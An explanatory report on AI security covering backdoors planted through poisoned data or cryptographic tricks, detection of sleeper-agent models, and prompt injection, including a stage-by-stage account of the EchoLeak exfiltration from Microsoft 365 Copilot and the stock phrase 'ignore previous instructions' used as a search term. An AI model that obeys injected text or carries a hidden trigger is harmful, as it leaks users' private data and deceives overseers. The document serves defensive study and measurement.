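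Anthropic argued that publishing the result would help defenders more than attackers. It said attackers' main obstacle was already getting a chosen page into the training data, and anyone who could guarantee that one page got in could simply make it longer. That is reasonable, but filtering is also harder when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. A filter that removes 99% of an attacker's 25,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

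### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that a defender would not find, however careful the inspection.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

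The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the company's model from one that an honest company would have produced with the agreed training method. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the black-box version of the definition, the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. In the much stronger white-box version, the inspector can also read every weight.

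Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. In almost every input the signature is invalid, and the original classifier decides. If the signature is valid, the backdoor returns whatever answer the company wants. An inspector without the secret key can't find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help the inspector make new ones, because old signatures can't be used to sign a new message. However, an inspector who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

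The white-box backdoor has no extra mechanism to notice. It works on a simple kind of model that classifies an input *x* by the sign of a sum:

*w*₁cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …

An honest company picks the *g* and *b* values at random and trains only the *w* values. The dishonest company chooses a secret key *k* and picks each *g* so that *g*·*k* is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Because cos(2π(*u* + ½)) = −cos(2π*u*), every term changes sign, which flips the decision.

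The *g* values look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who does not know *k*. The bank can therefore specify the data and the training method, check that the company followed both, and still receive a backdoored model. But this backdoor is easy to copy, because someone who obtains both the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to get the key.

The proofs need different assumptions, all of which most cryptographers accept but nobody has proved.

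| Backdoor | What the inspector can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check added to any classifier | Inputs and answers | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse |
| Altered random numbers in a cosine model | Everything, including the weights | Finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, is hard in the worst case |
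| Altered random numbers in a simple ReLU network | Everything, including the weights | Finding a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network, is hard |

ReLU networks are closer to modern models, but the proof covers only those with a single hidden layer of random features, not a large language model whose weights all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive further training. They also think data poisoning probably cannot produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing statistical methods can detect its traces. So the theorem does not imply that the backdoors in the 250-document study were undetectable.

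### Cryptographic results of 2026

AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography in 2026, but no published attack refutes the theorem's assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The black-box backdoor works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could use one other than HAWK.

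Anthropic's lattice results in November are more relevant to the theorem. They included a new method by which a large quantum computer could attack structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes encryption more efficient. The white-box proof for the cosine model relies on lattices in general, without that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack, with or without a quantum computer, on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of the four papers support the security of lattice encryption. The assumption behind the cosine backdoor is therefore, if anything, slightly better supported than before.

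CIRG also mentions somewhat faster attacks, using OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on structured lattices. That hypothesis is a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not rely on it. The new attacks are also still far too slow to count as "efficient" under the theorem's definition.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards. None of these announcements concerned planted cliques. Breaking particular algorithms would not show that one-way functions don't exist, but if an attacker had built a backdoor from an affected signature scheme, someone else might learn to forge the signatures.

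### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

The theorem rules out detecting such a backdoor, but a defender may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways to do this.

The bank could require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training method correctly. It would also have to supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company, because the company could plant the white-box backdoors by altering only those numbers. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. The proof helps only when the bank knows exactly which method it wants, not when it is paying for the company's expertise.

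Another approach is to train the delivered model a little more to try to damage the backdoor. This is unreliable because an attacker can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives identical answers but that standard training cannot change.

The bank could instead add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the company's secret alteration, the alteration no longer affects the result. This works even on a maliciously designed model, but the bank has to know roughly how large the alteration could be. A company that knows the noise level can use a bigger alteration, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate for honest applicants.

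### Detection in practice

No such proof exists for backdoors planted through poisoned data, and researchers have become better at finding them. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the hidden behaviour was to write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

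These figures are the most useful available to someone who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about the trigger. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of wrongly flagging none of the 13.

Other methods try to detect a backdoor as it activates. A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, and a linear probe is a simple formula that classifies them. In tests on sleeper-agent models, probes detected that the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, according to the same survey. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that did not, a probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though researchers built them from generic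 contrasts that did not include the trigger. Such a probe could stop an attack in progress, but it can't show that a model is clean before anyone has used the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into simpler features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off these features did not always stop the behaviour, but switching off certain others did. The researchers could compare prompts with and without the triggers because they had planted them, but a defender with an unknown model cannot make that comparison.

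A partial clue may be enough to start an investigation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that repeats an abusive sentence whenever a prompt begins with a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method's top suggestions for the trigger included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but a person with that list would have a good idea of what to try next.

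Hubinger and colleagues found that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised technique, removed backdoors more effectively and did not require knowledge of the trigger, but the evidence is limited to the models its developers tested.

### Tampering with public data and models

Much of the data that developers use is open to tampering. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public data set for training language models, which is about 1,700 times the poisoned share of the largest model's training data in the 250-document study. The estimate does not describe an observed attack, and Souly and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack on a real developer's model.

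Backdoored models are already publicly available, some of them openly labelled. Researchers published the "DEPLOYMENT" model so that others could study it. Another published set includes a model that drops its safeguards when a prompt appears between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. These models are well documented because their makers disclosed the triggers. A criminal would keep the trigger secret, so the known cases may be a poor guide to how many backdoored models exist. An attacker could also do harm without a backdoor in the weights, by uploading a model file that runs code when someone loads it.

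Scanning a whole public collection would be harder than scanning one suspicious model. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, and someone would have to investigate all 1,087 to find out which.

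## Hidden instructions in what assistants and agents read

Prompt injection only requires an attacker to write something that the model will read, whereas planting a backdoor requires influencing the model's training or altering its weights. The general weakness behind prompt injection has been public since 2022, yet researchers keep finding new ways to exploit it in new products.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

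Suppose a recruiter's software prompts a language model to score a CV against the job's requirements and includes the CV's text in the prompt. If an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, uses this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025).

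The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should come next. Nothing in the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can label the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, but these measures only reduce the chance that the model will follow instructions hidden in the CV.

SQL injection was a similar problem for databases, and programmers solved it by sending commands and user input separately, so that a database can never run the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He describes a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf.

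Some injections come from the user and resemble jailbreaks. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD turned off its customer-service chatbot after customers discovered that it would swear if they told it to. Indirect prompt injection is more dangerous because the attacker is someone else and the user is the victim. Anyone can email a person whose assistant reads their mailbox. An assistant that browses the web will read whatever a site's owner or a stranger in the comments has written, and a shared document can contain text that its readers never notice. Many assistants also have a memory, where they keep notes between conversations. An instruction saved there can influence answers long after the user has closed the page it came from.

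### The combination that lets data out

An assistant that only reads a hostile web page may write a bad summary. For an attacker to steal data through the assistant, three conditions must hold, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: the assistant can read private data, processes untrusted content, and can send information to the outside world.

A tool for connecting AI agents to GitHub met all three conditions by itself. It could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write. It could then propose changes to a project that made the private code visible to the attacker.

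Taking away any one of the three stops this kind of theft. Vendors usually take away the third, since an assistant that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. But it is hard to find every way data can leave. An assistant that can't send emails may still display pictures from the web, and the request for a picture can include stolen data in the address. Even if vendors block every route, an injected instruction can still make the assistant delete files or give the user false information.

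### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions. It answered employees' questions by searching their emails and files and adding relevant passages to the prompt. Researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through it and named the attack EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public information but did not reproduce it.

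The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence. It contains instructions for Copilot, phrased as if they were addressed to the employee. This phrasing got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections.

The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The email's instructions then make Copilot put the most sensitive details it has found into a web address that belongs to the attacker and include a link to that address in its answer. Microsoft's second safeguard removed external links from answers, but it recognised only the usual link notation and missed another valid one.

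The employee would still have to click the link. The researchers used an image instead, because the app that displays Copilot's answer fetches images automatically. A third safeguard allowed images only from approved domains, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The app contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen data in the address.

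The employee therefore only had to use Copilot as usual. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May, about four months after the report. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of EchoLeak on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. The published timeline starts with the discovery, so it does not show how long the flaw had been exploitable before then.

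Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The attack depended on four weak points at once: the classifier, the link filter, the Teams service and the way Copilot mixed outsiders' emails with internal files. Someone who found only one of these weak points might not have thought it urgent, as with the flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server.

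### Companies that plant recommendations

Some manipulators want an assistant to favour them and aren't after private data. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for the summary the visitor expects, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may treat it as the user's preference and recommend the company weeks later.

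Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts were written to put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package that supplies ready-made code for the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

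These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether later recommendations changed, and it said the effect varied between assistants and over time. The researchers also looked only at links sent by email, so the 31 companies are probably a small part of the total. There is good evidence that companies want this kind of influence and can easily try to get it, but it does not show that they are succeeding.

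The buttons would be hard to stop even with a perfect barrier between users' instructions and outside text, because the company's words reach the assistant as the user's own prompt. An assistant could ask for confirmation before storing anything from a link. Users can also check and delete what their assistant remembers, but they have little reason to look if they don't suspect a planted note.

### How common injected text is on the web

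Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions. They used about half of an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for 3,963 telltale phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They found 27,860 matches, many in articles and tutorials about prompt injection. After checking the matches, partly by grouping similar ones, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

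Site owners wrote about 81% of these injections themselves. To study the injections' aims, the researchers added examples from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387. The counts in the table add up to more than 15,387 because an injection can have more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
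| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software collects their pages. Promotion attempts were over 100 times as common as theft attempts, which fits Microsoft's findings. But the few injections aimed at customer-support agents could matter disproportionately, because those agents may have access to customers' data.

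Visitors would have seen very little of the injected text. About 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as comments in the page's code, and many of the others were in tiny or matching-colour text. The injections also lasted a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. That figure somewhat exaggerates how long a typical injection lasts, because a single snapshot is more likely to include long-lived injections than brief ones.

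Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 different injected pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that the instruction was hidden. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. A low success rate may be enough for a site owner whose pages thousands of assistants read, but the study tested only summarization, not complete agents that can take actions.

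The search would have missed injections in unusual wording or other languages, and pages that show the hidden text only to AI visitors. It also covered almost no social media. The true number is therefore higher, and it seems to be growing. Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, though it published no totals. Most of the injections it found were crude, and hardly any used the advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

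More serious attempts have followed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

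### Hidden flaw or accepted risk

Willison lists 14 products in which people found ways to steal data by prompt injection between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT and including Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, but then someone found another route in another product. In June 2025, the same month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature through a connected Gmail account. OpenAI fixed it in early August. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams broke AI agents within ten days, using four different attacks that relied on the same underlying flaw.

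It is therefore unclear whether each new route is a latent flaw, unknown to the vendor, or another instance of a risk that vendors knew about and accepted.

They are arguably latent flaws because a vendor can repair only a specific attack route. Salesforce's AI agent, for example, could load images only from approved domains, but Salesforce had let the registration of one of those domains expire. Researchers registered it and showed that customer data would arrive at their server. Salesforce could not have identified the unsafe domain just by knowing about prompt injection in general. Likewise, Microsoft had built three safeguards against attacks like EchoLeak and presumably did not know that one email could get past all of them.

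Vendors release assistants that meet Willison's three conditions even though they know these assistants are open to data theft. Notion, a maker of workplace software, released new AI agents in September 2025, and a researcher published a working attack within about a day, which suggests the flaw was foreseeable. Google's bug bounty program for its programming tool Antigravity listed data theft through prompt injection among the "known issues" for which it would not pay. One researcher said Google had classed a report of such an attack as "intended behavior".

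Vendors also admit that the problem will remain. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". OpenAI has introduced a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests, but the company's head of security said it is "not meant for everyone" because it makes the product less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief.

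Each description fits some cases, depending on whether the vendor knew of the particular route. The EchoLeak and Salesforce routes were latent flaws until researchers reported them, while Google had accepted the risk in Antigravity. A hole in Claude's tool for reading web pages is harder to classify. The tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. This limit was supposed to stop an attacker from making Claude put private data into an address. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could get around it by offering a separate link for each letter, so that the links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the hole but paid no reward, saying that it had already found it internally. If so, the flaw was no longer latent when Paul reported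 it, although users were still exposed to it.

This distinction also affects the discovery lag. If analysts counted the general weakness as the flaw, the lag would be zero or negative, as with jailbreaks that were public before a model's release, and the figures would omit the months in which EchoLeak was open. Measuring each route separately avoids this. Attackers still benefit from knowing about the general weakness, because they know what kind of route to look for in each new product. When a vendor accepts the risk, users who never agreed to it may bear the losses.

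### How much defences help

Defences against prompt injection often look better in tests than they would against a persistent attacker. Many tests use a fixed set of injections, whereas an adaptive attacker sees whether each attempt works and revises the next. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across several defences, the most effective fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the most effective adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had bypassed 12 defences in one study and all eight in another.

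In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without leaving a sign of it in the agent's final answer. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models have done much better in some tests. The results below for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat, The Decoder and Willison, and those for Gemini 4 Argon come from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

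| System | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode | 720 attempts across 72 scenarios | 0% |
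| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attack, 150 queries | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive attack, full budget | 34% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show how much depends on the setting and on the attacker's persistence. Opus 4.6 was safe in one environment and failed more than half the time in another. Without safeguards, attackers using the graphical interface succeeded on a single attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Some situations must be much harder to attack than others, because if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts would almost certainly be enough.

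Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in a November 2026 test, but a third of attacks on it still succeeded when the attacker, itself an AI model, could use its full budget. A real attacker who makes many failed attempts on someone else's assistant risks detection, but could avoid this by practising on a private account and sending the victim only the version that works.

The zeros for Claude are impressive, especially since the security company Trajectory Labs ran the 720 attempts with scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. But Anthropic commissioned the test, and 72 scenarios are not many. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 4% at 95% confidence. Willison would like more independent evidence. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking setup command that steals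 data, and he cannot see how auto mode would catch it.

Auto mode lets Claude Code take actions it judges safe without asking the user each time. The older approach, asking for approval, works badly because people get used to agreeing. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands.

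A different kind of defence assumes that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and limits what it can do when that happens. David C recommends ordinary software rules, such as reducing an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant processing a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. This would have blocked EchoLeak, but it would also stop an assistant from using internal files to answer a customer's email, which is the kind of task people buy assistants for.

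Such rules can also have holes, as Claude's web tool and Salesforce's list of domains did. But a faulty rule has a specific fix, unlike a model's general tendency to follow instructions. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody knew as of June 2026 whether the most advanced systems of this type would withstand a strong adaptive attack. Their developers had reported good results, but so had the developers of earlier defences that later failed.

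## Who finds the flaw first

When Ayush Paul reported a flaw in Claude's web-reading tool, Anthropic said it had already found the flaw. An attacker could have found it before either of them. The harm a hidden flaw does depends largely on who finds it first, and simple arithmetic shows how much each side gains by searching faster.

### The odds in a simple race

Suppose that attackers find a particular flaw at a constant rate *a* and defenders find it at a constant rate *d*. If *a* is 0.1 a year, attackers searching alone would need ten years on average. When both sides search, someone finds the flaw after an average of 1/(*a* + *d*) years, and the chance that attackers get there first is:

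*a*/(*a* + *d*)

With *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, the first discovery takes 2.5 years on average, and attackers make it 25% of the time.

When attackers find the flaw first, defenders take another 1/*d*, or 3.3 years, on average to find it, and the attackers can use it secretly until then. The time defenders have already spent searching doesn't shorten this wait, because at a constant rate of discovery, their chance of finding the flaw in the next month is the same however long they have searched.

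Defenders' odds are much worse when a system has many flaws. With 20 flaws, the chance that attackers find at least one first is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%. If defenders triple their discovery rate to 0.9 a year, the chance that attackers find any given flaw first falls to 10%, but they still have an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 first.

| Defenders' rate per year | Attackers win a given flaw | Attackers win at least one of 20 | Average time they keep it secret | Total secret time across 20 flaws |
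|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 99.7% | 3.3 years | 16.7 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 88% | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 2.8 | 3.4% | 50% | 4 months | 3 months |

Tripling the defenders' rate reduces the attackers' total secret time by 87%, as the last column shows, because attackers find fewer flaws first and keep each one for less time. The 88% shows little of this benefit. It matters more for the theft of a model's weights, which takes only one flaw for a short time, while total secret time matters more when someone uses an assistant to read a company's mail and gains more the longer the flaw lasts.

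If both sides search ten times as fast, attackers still find the flaw first 25% of the time. The average wait for the first discovery falls from 2.5 years to three months. When attackers find the flaw first, the average time it stays secret falls from 3.3 years to four months. Speeding up both sides equally therefore seems to make everyone safer.

This isn't always true, because people eventually replace software. Take a well-hidden flaw with *a* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.03, in a program that everyone stops using after five years. Nobody finds the flaw before then in 82% of cases, and attackers find it first in 4.5%. If both sides search ten times as fast, attackers find it first in 22% of cases. Averaged over all cases, the time that attackers can secretly use the flaw rises from about six weeks to about five months. Faster searching on both sides shortens the life of flaws that people would have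 found anyway, but it also uncovers flaws that nobody would have found before the software was replaced.

### Why discovery rates change

People have to learn how a program works before they can find its flaws. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. For each release, they compared the time from its release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time between the first report and the second.

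Clark and colleagues found that for 62% of software releases, the wait for the first reported flaw was longer than the wait between the first report and the second. If the discovery rate were constant, this would happen about half the time. It would happen less often if the easiest flaws came to light soon after release, as studies of ordinary bugs suggest. The median wait for the first report was 110 days, a grace period they called the honeymoon.

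"Familiarity Breeds Contempt" attributes the honeymoon, the time between a software release and the first public report of a flaw in it, mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with new software. Releases that reused a lot of old code had shorter honeymoons, although that code had already survived years of use. Being able to read the code did not seem to shorten the honeymoon, which had a median of 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed ones. The study used only public reports, so it would have missed an attacker who found a flaw in the first week and kept quiet.

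The honeymoon gives whoever releases a new AI product a small advantage, but only if the product is unfamiliar. Notion's agents had almost no honeymoon because prompt injection was already a familiar weakness. AI tools that search for flaws could also shorten honeymoons by making unfamiliar code quicker to understand, though the 2010 study is too old to show this.

### Flaws that come in groups, and flaws that nobody wants

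The figure of 99.7% also assumes that the 20 races are independent. But one discovery often leads to others, as when the ring attack on KataGo led to the discovery of flaws in other Go programs. In the extreme case, a single technique reveals all 20 flaws, so attackers have a 25% chance of winning every race and a 75% chance of winning none. They still win five races on average, but their chance of winning at least one falls to 25%.

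For defenders, this means bad outcomes are rarer but much worse. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) gives the example of the cryptographic processors that protect PINs in cash machines. They had existed for about 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

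In the race, every flaw also counts as equally useful to an attacker. If only four of the 20 pass the three-part test for a weaponizable flaw, the chance that attackers find at least one of those four first is 68%, and tripling the defenders' rate halves this to 34%. Extra searching therefore looks more worthwhile when few flaws are dangerous. But defenders often cannot tell in advance which four matter, so they may spend most of their time on the other 16.

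### Does openness help attackers or defenders?

Publishing a system's code makes it easier for everyone to search for flaws. Open-source programmers have long argued that this improves security because more people can find and fix flaws, while some opponents have replied that it helps attackers. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson (2002) argued that under ideal conditions, publishing the code helps attackers and defenders equally.

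He starts by observing that testers find the easiest flaws first, so progress slows. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that another hour reveals a flaw is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. If *K* is 1 and defenders have tested a program for 10,000 hours, an attacker will need about 10,000 more hours to find a flaw.

Now suppose that the vendor hides the code, which makes every flaw λ times harder to find. An hour of the attacker's work achieves only 1/λ as much as before. But the defenders' testing was also less effective. Their *t* hours count as only *t*/λ, so they have left more flaws behind. The two effects cancel out:

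*K*/(*t*/λ) × 1/λ = *K*/*t*

With λ = 5, the defenders' 10,000 hours count as 2,000 effective hours. Flaws are then five times as easy to find per effective hour, but the attacker works at a fifth of the speed, so the attacker still needs about 10,000 hours. In the simple race, this is the same as dividing both *a* and *d* by five.

The effects of hiding the code cancel out only if it slows defenders as well as attackers. A vendor's own staff can still read the code, but Anderson expected tens of thousands of outside users to do far more testing in total than a few dozen employees. AI tools weaken that assumption, because a vendor can now run large automated searches on code that outsiders can't see. If those searches amount to more testing than users do, secrecy would favour the defender.

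Anderson's 2005 paper lists the other ideal conditions. There must be enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, the flaws must be independent and similar, people must find them at random, and defenders must fix each one immediately. Real defenders often take much longer. IBM used to repair bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Anderson's team gave another vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

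Anderson thought a more important departure from the ideal was that a very large number of rare flaws favours the attacker. Suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of searching to find. An attacker who will accept any of them needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker found.

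The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws could do more harm than good if attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones. Each repair would then hardly make the patched software more secure, while the announcement would show attackers how to break into every unpatched copy. The argument depends on the rate of rediscovery, because it fails if the two sides often find the same flaws.

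### What open model weights change

Anderson's argument about software also helps to separate the effects of publishing a model's weights on attackers and defenders. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, instead of inferring them from its replies. Outside researchers can use the weights in the same way, and some defensive tools need them, such as Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which reconstructs triggers from the model itself. Publishing the weights therefore probably helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster.

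The condition that defenders fix each flaw immediately holds even less well for open-weight models than for software. A company that runs its own model can replace it for everyone on the same day. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that they switch. Retraining may also leave close variants of the weakness in place, as it did in KataGo. In Anderson's model, defenders' testing is worth as much as attackers' because each repair removes a flaw for good.

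Attackers can also practise on open-weight models unobserved, whereas failed attacks on a company's own service may alert the company. If the finished attack also works on closed models, the developers of those models bear some of the risk of another company's decision to publish its weights.

These differences suggest that open weights help attackers more than open code does, at least for weaknesses that developers can't properly repair. They don't show that open weights help attackers more than they help defenders overall. Showing that would require measuring how quickly each side finds flaws in comparable open and closed models.

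### How often two people find the same flaw

In the RAND study of secret exploits, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery in most of the software they studied. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them.

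The table also includes two earlier estimates that Herr and colleagues cite, by Ozment and by Finifter and colleagues.

| Sample | Share found more than once |
|---|---|
| Microsoft security bulletins, 2002 to 2004 (Ozment) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome (Finifter and colleagues) | 4.6% |
| OpenSSL | About 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| Chrome | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% (77 of 352) |

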